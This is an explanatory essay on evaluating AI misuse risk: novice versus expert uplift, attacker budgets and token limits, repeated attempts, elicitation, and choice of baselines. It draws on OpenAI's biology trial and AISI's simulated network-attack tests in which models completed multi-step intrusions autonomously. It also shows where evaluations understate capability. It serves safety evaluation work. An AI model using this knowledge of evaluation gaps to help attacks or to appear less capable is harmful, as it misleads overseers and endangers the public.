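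Suppose 1,000 novices and 10 experts each make one attempt, and their chances of success rise by 0.9 and 6 percentage points respectively, as they did for the one-week novice and the expert in the earlier table. The novices again have 9 extra successes, while the experts have 0.6 (10 × 6%). Each expert's chance rises nearly seven times as much as each novice's, but the novices as a group have 15 times as many extra successes. With these rises, novices add more successes than experts whenever there are at least seven novices attempting for every expert.

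That comparison doesn't account for severity. If an expert's success does more than 15 times as much damage as a novice's, the ten experts add more harm than the thousand novices. A factor of 15 is plausible, since one cyberattack may take down a shop's website for an afternoon and another may cut off a region's power for days.

The reply also works only if novices gain something, because a thousand novices who each gain nothing still gain nothing in total. The next table, also with invented numbers, covers three successive models, with 1,000 novices and 10 experts trying each time.

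| Model | Rise for novices | Rise for experts | Extra successes, novices | Extra successes, experts | Experts' share of extra harm, equal damage | Experts' share, 20 times the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 points | 2 points | 0 | 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Middle | 0.05 points | 4 points | 0.5 | 0.4 | 44% | 94% |
| Late | 0.9 points | 6 points | 9 | 0.6 | 6% | 57% |

Even a perfect study of novices would find no effect from the early model, although that model already helps experts. The middle model raises novices' success rate by far too little for any realistic trial to detect, yet novices account for more than half of the extra successes. Novices account for a clear majority only with the late model, and even then experts would account for most of the extra damage if each of their successes did 20 times as much damage as a novice's.

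So the two sides are partly answering different questions. Experts are the better group to watch for early warning, and novices may well account for most of the successful attacks later on. Neither point supports testing novices alone. The relevant number is also how many people attempt an attack, which nobody knows. Far more people lack biology degrees than have them, but the ratio among would-be attackers could be quite different, because someone who plans an attack may study the subject first.

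Starting with the easiest tasks is therefore a reasonable way to screen a weak model. But once a model can do a fair number of the basic tasks by itself, a null result with beginners is weak evidence about how much it could help people who know what to ask.

### OpenAI's test of experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) tested experts and novices separately. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly gave half of each group only the internet, and the other half the internet and GPT-4, the language model it was evaluating. Everyone then completed five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours that involved no laboratory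 work.

Specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and the scoring guide. Graders marked each answer out of 10 for accuracy (whether it contained the key steps) and completeness (whether it contained the details those steps need). They did not know whether the person had used the model.

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-4 | Research version that answers dangerous questions | Standard version, which may refuse |
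| Rise in accuracy, out of 10 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Rise in completeness, out of 10 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Conversations with a refusal or technical error | About 1% | About 10% |

None of these rises was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, though it notes that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. The model saved neither group any time.

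The experts' accuracy rose three and a half times as much as the students', but the experts also had a more helpful model, so the difference is not good evidence that experts gain first. OpenAI noticed that people with the standard version spent a fair amount of their time trying to get round its refusals. The effect of expertise therefore can't be separated from the effect of safeguards. OpenAI itself declines to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups, for the further reason that the students were more educated and experienced than it had intended, with a median age of 25.

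The different versions also make the students' result a poor fit for an inability claim, because such a claim is about the model without its safeguards and only the experts' half of the study tested that version.

On two of the five tasks, access to GPT-4 brought the students up to the level of experts who had only the internet. That counts as uplift under the cyber template, which defines it as reaching the level of a higher tier. Averaged over all five tasks, the students gained a quarter of a point out of ten. OpenAI had no rule for deciding which result mattered. It treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of concern, and more people with the model reached that score on almost every task, though again the difference was not statistically significant. But OpenAI wrote that nobody yet knew how much extra information would be dangerous.

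OpenAI summarised its finding as "at most a mild uplift" that was too small to be conclusive, and added that the research version may help experts find information. One forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, which is a stronger claim than the data support. With about 25 people in each arm, a difference must be at least about 0.8 standard deviations for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Correcting for many comparisons makes detection harder. OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects.

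The result is now dated, since it concerns a 2023 model tested without web browsing or other tools. By June 2025 OpenAI no longer expected the effect to stay mild. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems said some successors of o3, the company's reasoning model at the time, would probably reach its high-risk level for biology. The stated worry was "novice uplift", meaning help for people with little or no scientific background. This was a forecast, not a test result, but it shows that a finding of "mild uplift" can soon go out of date.

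### Why are claims about states the hardest to test?

Nobody can recruit an intelligence agency for a trial the way OpenAI recruited a hundred biologists and students. A trial of OC4 operations with 25 teams in each of two arms would need 50 teams of 100 people for a year, which is 5,000 person-years of work and up to $500 million. At OC5, comparing one team with the model to one without it would take 2,000 people several years and up to $2 billion. The people would also need expertise years ahead of anything public, and most of those who have it work for the states in question.

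A developer can't easily claim absolute inability either. The most capable states already succeed at many serious attacks, so the claim that they would fail even with the model is usually false before anyone tests the model. The developer can still claim that the model gives states no uplift, but this requires knowing how well they do without it.

States keep their attack capabilities secret, and national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also found that experts agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do. The cost of an operation is no guide to a state's ability, because a state that has already paid for its tools and staff can carry out one more operation for much less than a newcomer would spend.

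Evaluators also don't know how well a state would do with the model. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a private database of software vulnerabilities, which a state could use to train the model further. Evaluators who train the model on public data may then see failures that a state would not. Evaluators can follow public leaderboards to keep up with the best elicitation methods, but an intelligence agency has little reason to post its results there.

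These two gaps bias the estimate of uplift in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel. An evaluator who underestimates what a state can do alone will overestimate the uplift, while underestimating what the state could get out of the model makes the estimate too low.

Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the capability thresholds conservatively, so that a model that passes would not become dangerous with a state's better data. They also suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities, who may know of attack methods that governments keep secret. Both would help, but deciding how much margin is enough requires an estimate of how much difference the private data would make, and the developer is poorly placed to make one. A government partner may know more, though outsiders would then have to trust a judgement they cannot check.

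The template's definition of uplift fails for well-resourced states. They are the highest tier, so under that definition no model could ever uplift them.

A model is more likely to increase the number of operations a state can run than the chance that each one succeeds. Suppose a state runs 100 operations a year with 100 people on each. If a model lets 50 people do the work of 100, the same 10,000 people can run 200 operations. Each operation is as likely to succeed as before, so p₁ − p₀ is zero, but the number of successful attacks doubles. A developer could look for this gain by timing a few professionals on routine parts of the work, but would still have to judge how far the results apply to an agency of thousands.

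### What does skill mean when the model does most of the work?

At least in cybersecurity, an attacker's skill is becoming less of a limit on what they can do, which weakens an assumption behind all of these ladders. OpenAI explained in September 2026 that a model reaches its Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems "without human intervention" or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". In either case, the user has little to do. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its model GPT-6 Astra meets the Critical threshold and, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit such flaws "without a person guiding each step".

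While models mainly give advice, experts probably benefit first, because they can judge the advice, but full automation can reverse that order. In another invented case, a model completes a whole attack by itself 40% of the time. A novice with a 0.1% chance alone now has about 40%, simply by starting the model. An expert with a 60% chance alone has 76% if the expert and the model each try and their failures are independent (1 − 0.4 × 0.6). The novice gains about 40 points and the expert 16. Once a model can do the entire job, novices catch up quickly, and their uplift may arrive in one jump instead of through the gradual stages of the three-model table.

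Some evidence from biology points the same way, though only for work at a computer. On three of the four benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, novices with AI models beat experts who had only the internet. Where the models scored even higher on their own, describing the actor as "a novice in biology" does very little to predict the result and may even mislead, because the person is lowering the score.

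Skill still matters, but the skills that matter have changed. Physical work still takes practice, and OpenAI stressed in 2024 that its written tasks did not test whether anyone could make anything. Someone also has to choose a goal, notice when the model has gone wrong and decide whether to carry on. Skill at using AI models matters as well. About half of the students in OpenAI's study used language models every day, and very few of the experts did, so the "novices" had more experience with the models. OpenAI found no effect of this experience on accuracy, but its groups were small and GPT-4 mostly answered questions. Experience might matter more with a model that works for hours on its own.

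A useful description of the actor would include experience with AI models as well as years of training in the field. It would also need to cover cases in which no person is malicious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's framework requires safeguards for Astra even when only OpenAI uses it, because the model has cyber capabilities and can act autonomously. RAND's scale has no level for an attack that the model itself starts.

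When a person starts an attack and the model carries it out, two equally untrained beginners may still have very different chances of success, because one may be able to afford only a single run and the other thousands.

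## How much time, money and computing is the actor assumed to have?

Every test of a model has a budget, whether or not the developer mentions it. The robot-dog teams had one day, and the people in OpenAI's biology trial had up to five hours. When a model works alone, evaluators usually limit its tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and that developers charge for. A limit may reflect the resources an attacker would have, or only the evaluators' own schedule and funding. An inability claim should depend only on limits that reflect an attacker's resources.

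### Which budgets belong to the actor?

| Budget | For the actor | For the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | The hours of attention the actor can give | How long participants work |
| Calendar time | The weeks or years before the actor gives up | The time left before release |
| Money | Everything the actor can spend, on people and materials as well as computing | The cost of the test |
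| Equipment | What the actor owns, rents or can get into | What the evaluators supply |
| Attempts | The number of chances to succeed | The number of runs from which to estimate one chance |
| Tokens | As many as time and money allow | A cap on each run |
| Elicitation | Whatever the actor can build or copy | Work on the model before the test |

Evaluators should match the actor's working hours, calendar time, money and equipment as closely as they can. The number of times they run a test is not equivalent to the actor's number of attempts. Ten test runs give a rough estimate of how likely a single attempt is to succeed, whereas an actor who tries a hundred times has a hundred chances to succeed.

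A token cap is a limit on the evaluation, not on the actor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) stops its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this understates what the models can do. An attacker has no need for comparable results, and so would not stop there for that reason. Elicitation effort is also the evaluator's, but it stands in for the work that the actor, or anyone whose software the actor can copy, might do to get more out of the model.

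Working hours no longer track calendar time when a model does the work. In four weeks, a person who works 40 hours a week works 160 hours. A model that runs day and night works 672, and ten copies work 6,720. A time limit of "several weeks", like the one the cyber template gives its technical non-expert, is therefore a poor guide to how much work gets done unless it comes with a limit on money.

### AISI's 32-step network attack

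In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens per run. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

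| Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete attacks in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July, updated August | 1 |

The last row comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model that its developer planned to let anyone download. By the time of this test, four closed models had completed the attack, and the best two had done so in 6 and 7 of their 10 runs.

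Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds. Three completions are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be luck, although the later version also completed a second simulated network that the earlier one had failed to complete. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives AISI's initial figure for GPT-5.5 as 2 of 10, one fewer than AISI reported in May.

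The token limit matters more than luck. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it had tested by mid-2026 could complete the attack with a budget under 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, evaluators would have recorded no completions for either version of Mythos Preview or for GPT-5.5, and a developer could have said that none of them could complete the attack, which would have been true for that budget. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so the other 20 million tokens would cost about $17 at that price. Even if Mythos Preview is several times as expensive, almost any attacker could afford them.

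AISI's limit may also be too low. Mythos Preview's scores were still rising at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects they would keep rising with more tokens.

On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, the token limit changes the results just as much. AISI estimates the longest task, in hours of an expert's time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models of mid-2026, that was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI also found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and serious attacks tend to be long.

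*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the tokens adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5 after that another 100 million. Tests with small token budgets can therefore miss abilities that appear with larger ones.

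The newest result is on a harder network, Zero Energy, which AISI did not deliberately make vulnerable. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and $429.

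The cyber template's technical non-expert has $1,000, enough for five such runs with GPT-6.2 Astra or two with GPT-6 Astra, so the cost of computing would not have stopped this actor. Other obstacles might have, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and switched off one of the network's protections, nobody was watching for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

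### How much do repeated attempts add?

If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 2% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 18% in ten attempts and about 87% in a hundred. About half of the actors who keep trying will have succeeded by their 35th attempt.

Absolute inability is very hard to prove for an actor who can try many times. To keep the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts below 5%, the success rate per attempt must be below about 0.05%. Ten failures in ten runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below 26%. Evaluators would need about 5,800 failures in a row to show that it is below 0.05%, which would cost about half a million dollars at $85 a run. They would do better to find out why the model fails. If it always stops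 at the same step for the same reason, a few runs may be more informative than thousands of unexplained failures.

The formula also overstates the danger when attempts are not independent. Suppose the 2% is an average over targets, and the model always succeeds against one target in fifty and never against the rest. An actor who attacks the same target a hundred times still has a 2% chance. If the model instead has a 4% chance against half of the targets and none against the others, a hundred attempts at one target give about a 49% chance. An actor who will accept any target can switch to a new one after each failure, and for that actor the 87% is about right in both cases.

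How an actor divides the budget also matters, since repeated attempts help only if a single attempt is long enough to succeed. Ten runs of 10 million tokens use as many tokens as one run of 100 million, but on The Last Ones all ten would have failed, because a complete attack needed 30 million.

Some failures prevent the actor from trying again. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a 10% chance of detection, and detection rules out further attempts. The overall chance of success then can't exceed 2 ÷ (2 + 10), or about 17%, however many attempts the actor plans. If instead the only limit is that the actor has material for three attempts, the chance is about 6%. But an actor who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, and one who can practise in private may fail many times before taking any risk.

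AISI's results on The Last Ones don't show how often detection would end an attempt, because that network had no defenders and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The Zero Energy results don't show this either. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that they are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Multiplying up a success rate from either network would therefore give too high a figure for a well-defended target.

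### Two solved problems or five?

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, is a harmless example, from mathematics, of a test with set limits on money and time. It covers 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the proof. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the others solved none.

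The research organisation Epoch AI, which runs the test, then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems using over $220,000 of computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A developer who reported only the official count would understate what someone with $220,000 in all could do with the model, though the count would be accurate for someone with $300 and one attempt per problem.

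Epoch allowed more money per attempt, but it also varied the software around the model and tried some problems more often than others, so the two counts can't show what a larger budget alone would have achieved. The budget does seem to have mattered, because every solution to the three extra problems cost between $363 and $1,384, above the official limit of $300. The model solved two of those problems in only one of three attempts, which suggests that repetition mattered as well.

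Even the official count depends on the spending limit. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch metered it at those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half the model's actual prices. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had really spent $545 to $572. The model had also solved a third problem in this run for $405, but Epoch removed that solution from the score. The run therefore produced two solutions under $300 and three under about $550, and it probably cost closer to $37,000 than $20,000. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the mistake also gave the model the wrong balance while it worked, and that the model might have paced its work differently with the correct one.

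The repeated attempts also show that attempts at the same problem can be far from independent. GPT-6 Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but it failed in all 172 attempts at 56 other problems. Across these 56 problems and the five it solved, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7%. If every attempt at every problem had had that chance of success, the model would have solved about 13 problems instead of five.

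Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's own page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. The count includes solutions by people as well as by AI, and many of them came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. Epoch had complained in its announcement that AI companies disclose little about the attempts and computing behind such results. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell what budget the extra solutions took.

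### How hard should evaluators try to bring out a model's ability?

More tokens help only if the software around the model can use them. For their runs of up to 50 million tokens, AISI's evaluators had to add a tool that let the models keep track of more of their earlier work. A test with a large token budget but poor software may therefore understate what a model can do.

Under the cyber template, elicitation effort should match the actor in the risk model. At the most demanding level, evaluators give the model tools and agent software, train it further on relevant data, and keep improving this setup on practice tasks until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and more work brings little gain. Goemans and colleagues say evaluators should ideally stop only when no known method would predictably bring a large improvement. Evaluators also document the process so that independent reviewers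 can examine it along with transcripts of the runs.

The effort evaluators put into elicitation should match the best help the actor could obtain, which may be far better than anything the actor could build. Results from a model that experts have spent months improving may be a poor guide to what a beginner would get from it, if the beginner has no access to those improvements. But elicitation is easier to pass on than skill. Once an expert has published good agent software, a beginner can download it, and buying more tokens takes no expertise. If the model's weights are public, a stranger can also train it further and share the result. For a downloadable model, the right level of effort for a beginner may therefore be almost the same as for an expert.

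When the actor is a state, evaluators can't meet the rule, because the state may train the model on secret data they don't have. Even good data may not be enough, because the examples may demonstrate a method that doesn't suit the model when another method might have worked.

The conservative thresholds that Goemans and colleagues recommend would have to leave a wide margin, because AISI considers a rise from 5% to 30% possible from extra tokens, even without better data or software.

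### When does a claim about a budget expire?

A thousand dollars buys more computing each year. A claim that nobody with $1,000 can use a model to do something may therefore become false even if the model and the actor stay the same. In July 2026 AISI compared the costs of older closed models and newer ones that anyone can download. On a test called The Last Ones, the downloadable GLM-5.2 got as far as the closed Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier. A full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5.

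Cost fell much more steeply on shorter tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on them overall as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. On the tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much, but these tasks were easy for both models. On The Last Ones, a run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19, but the model did not get as far as Opus 4.5. AISI based its figures for the newer models on advertised prices, and its own costs may have been different.

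Suppose an attack would take 100 runs at $85 each. An actor with $1,000 could not afford the $8,500 total, but a tenfold fall in price would bring it down to $850. That fall would take about two years at the pace of the GLM-5.2 comparison, or about three months at the pace of the DeepSeek comparison on easy tasks. Neither pace is a forecast, but a developer who relies on the cost of an attack would need to know which is closer to the actual rate.

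A limit set in tokens doesn't become outdated when prices fall, but it can when tools improve, because better software may let the same model do more with the same number of tokens or keep making progress where it used to get stuck. Developers can repeat the test on either a closed or a downloadable model. If the old result no longer holds, they can restrict a closed model they run, but they can't recall copies of a downloadable one.

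### Can an assumed budget be too large?

An actor with unlimited independent attempts will eventually succeed if each attempt has any chance of success above zero, so even a very weak model might fail a test that required developers to prove inability at every possible budget. No real actor has unlimited money, and tests that assume otherwise could keep useful models off the market because of attacks that nobody could afford.

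Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, calculated that a human expert would do the work in AISI's 32-step attack more cheaply, quickly and reliably than Mythos Preview at April's prices. If that was right, an attacker with money had little reason to use the model. But an attacker also has to find an expert willing to commit a crime and keep quiet about it, which may be harder than finding the money. Prices have also changed. A median run on Zero Energy costs $168, which would pay an expert for less than two hours at an assumed $100 an hour. Zero Energy is a different network, so this doesn't refute Bowley's calculation, but it makes his conclusion doubtful for newer models.

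Evaluators can better address this worry by testing at several budgets and then checking which ones a given actor could afford. RAND's levels supply rough limits. If they spent everything on runs at $168 each, an OC1 hobbyist with $1,000 could buy 5 runs, an OC2 attacker with $10,000 could buy 59, and an OC3 gang with $1 million could buy nearly 6,000. Evaluators can match the hobbyist's budget exactly, but they could hardly match the gang's and would have to extrapolate from smaller tests.

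The cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, helps to show how a sensible attacker would divide a budget among runs. AISI and Irregular found that this cost first falls as the token limit on each run rises, because very short runs rarely succeed. It then rises, because the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or is on a hopeless path. An attacker who wants many successes would set the limit near where the cost per success is lowest, while one who needs only a single success might set it much higher.

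Evaluators don't always need to know the actor's budget precisely. On a set of health questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget, so a richer user would have got the same result. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, as in programming and cyber tasks, and it is trying to work out how large a budget must be before a model stops reaching harder tasks. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, has results suggesting that large budgets may not keep helping on all software engineering tasks either. Where scores have levelled off, richer actors would fail too, at least with the same tools. On The Last Ones, scores were still rising at 100 million tokens, so a failure there supports an inability claim only for actors who could not afford more tokens.

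## What is the actor assumed to have without the model?

An attacker who cannot use a new AI model still has a computer, a search engine and, by now, other companies' AI models. A developer claiming no uplift chooses which of these to compare the new model with. The table below uses the same invented novice, who has six months and a 14% chance of success with the new model, and changes only the baseline.

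| Baseline | Question it answers | Chance at the baseline | 14% as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | How much does the model add to what the novice remembers? | 0.2% | 70 |
| Internet search without AI | Does it add anything to what the novice could look up? | 2% | 7 |
| The tools of a fixed past year | How much have AI and other tools added since then? | 4% | 3.5 |
| The developer's earlier model | What does this release change for the developer's users? | 12% | 1.2 |
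| The best competing or downloadable model | What does it add to what people can get elsewhere? | 14% | 1 |
| An expert with internet search | Does it bring the novice up to expert level? | 60% | 0.23 |

So a developer could report a seventyfold gain or none at all from the same test.

Hardly anyone would plan an attack from memory, so a large gain over a baseline with no tools is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Finding no gain over that baseline would be stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability, because a model that adds nothing to what a novice remembers is unlikely to add anything to what the novice can look up.

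Trials with people often use internet search as the baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a large trial on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The researchers invited over 7,000 people, ended up with 527 usable red teams of non-specialists, and compared an unreleased model with "existing public tools", by which they meant internet access. In 2026 most people would also count free AI models as existing public tools, so a reader who saw only that phrase could easily misunderstand what the trial measured.

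A developer can easily compare a new model with its earlier one by running the same tests on both. However, the comparison doesn't show whether the earlier model was safe. If the first assessment was wrong, relying on a finding of "no material change" repeats the mistake.

The expert row differs from the others because its 60% is the expert's chance of success, which serves as a bar for the novice to reach, as in the cyber template. A model can beat experts on a written test while people who use it gain little. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that leading models score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge and experts about 22%, but the uplift measured over the whole path to a biological weapon remains low and uncertain and has not risen steadily from one model to the next.

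Developers also need to define "expert". *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), notes that developers may claim scores "above human average" without making clear how expert those humans were. It asks developers to describe whom they recruited, how they got the best performance from those people and how the humans' test differed from the model's.

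### Where the idea of marginal risk came from

Comparing a model with what already exists became a distinct method during the debate over open models, whose weights anyone can download. Some researchers had shown that these models could produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and others replied that the information was already on the internet. A policy brief summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add relative to closed models or older technologies.

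Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this proposal into a procedure. They define marginal risk as the additional risk to society from open models, relative to older technologies, closed models or another reference point. An analyst works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers might be and what resources they have.
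2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk.
5. Ask how hard the added risk would be to defend against.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Marginal risk differs from uplift because it also takes defences into account. A model might help a scammer write much better emails, which is uplift, but the marginal risk is small if spam filters catch those emails as reliably as they caught the old ones.

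Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected input until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing whether a system can be broken into. Defenders could also use AI. For fake intimate images, they judged the marginal risk considerable. Photoshop had existed for decades, but open image models let people with no skill make such pictures of a particular person, and victims had already come forward.

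The cyber finding dates from February 2024 and depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption looks much weaker now that Kimi K3, an open model, has completed AISI's 32-step network attack, though it did so only once and the network was undefended.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps and found six incomplete. They said these six were insufficient on their own to show an increased risk, though this didn't make them wrong. A developer who bears the burden of proof cannot treat the lack of evidence for added risk as evidence that a model adds none.

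The procedure has limits that its inventors acknowledge. It doesn't weigh risks against the benefits of release, and it can't cover threats that nobody has thought of. It also lets the analyst choose the baseline, which may be the present situation, a more restricted release or a hypothetical alternative. This choice mattered less in 2024 than it does today because few capable open models existed then.

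### Before or after AI?

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by giving the actor only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies did not consistently specify which type they used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise lists human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own last model and competitors' models as baselines that developers use.

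The pre-AI label is imprecise. GPT-4, the model in OpenAI's trial with biologists and students, came out in 2023, so "the technology of 2023" may or may not include it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) instead uses a baseline that excludes only large language models, so the actor could still have other kinds of AI, such as programs that predict protein shapes.

A release from November 2026 shows how much a risk rating can depend on the choice of baseline. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the company's first open model, Beam, as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This rating means that, relative to comparable open models, Beam does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence or materially expand the threats. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, Beam scored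 61%, the highest of 13 open models. GLM-5.2 was second with 60.7%, and the reference score for human experts was 31%.

On this test, Beam adds almost nothing over GLM-5.2 but scores about twice as high as the experts. The test measures knowledge, not what a person could do with the model's help, so it doesn't show that Beam is dangerous. But all 13 models beat the expert reference, and the developer of nearly any of them could now cite the other twelve to argue that its own model adds little.

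### How small steps add up

Suppose a developer may release a model without stronger safeguards if it less than doubles a novice's chance of success compared with the previous model. A novice with only internet search has a 2% chance, and each of five successive releases multiplies the chance by 1.4.

| Release | Novice's chance | Compared with the previous release | Compared with internet search alone |
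|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.8% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Second | 3.9% | 1.4 times | 1.96 times |
| Third | 5.5% | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 1.4 times | 3.8 times |
| Fifth | 10.8% | 1.4 times | 5.4 times |

All five releases pass. Together they raise the novice's chance from 2% to about 11%, a factor of about 5.4 (1.4⁵). If the developer had kept internet search as the baseline, the third release would have failed.

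A single model that took novices from 2% to 11% would have failed the rule. The outcome therefore depends on how often companies release models, even though novices end up equally capable either way. This can happen without anyone gaming the rule, since a company that releases more often will take smaller steps. The five models could also come from five companies, each correctly reporting that its model added little to what already existed.

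A limit on the difference also drifts if it is measured from the previous release. If the novice's chance of success keeps growing by a factor of 1.4 with each release, a rule against any rise of 10 percentage points or more over the previous release would first block the ninth model, which raises the chance from about 30% to 41%. The same rule would block the sixth model if the rise were measured from the original 2%.

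Alaga and Chen warn of this pattern, in which the risk added by each model seems safe but the total becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, called the pattern "risk creep" in a June 2025 report. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily let risk grow exponentially. In the example, risk does grow exponentially until the chance of success gets close to 100%.

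### The case for a moving baseline

A fixed baseline also has problems. Once the third release has failed, every later model at least as helpful will fail too, including one that adds nothing to models anyone can download. If a company restricts that model, it loses customers, while attackers use something else. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that an open model that only replicates capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere adds minimal risk.

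The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could handicap a careful developer when others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. But OpenAI's framework uses a fixed baseline year of 2021, and Anthropic's initial assessments use 2023.

It is also hard for a trial to recreate conditions from before people used AI models, because participants in 2026 can't unlearn what the models have taught them, and the websites they visit now contain a lot of AI-written text. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* instead estimates the baseline from historical rates, past incidents and experts' judgement. This avoids the need for a control group, but a historical rate of attacks depends on both how many people tried and how often they succeeded, so it can't give p₀ without the number of attempts.

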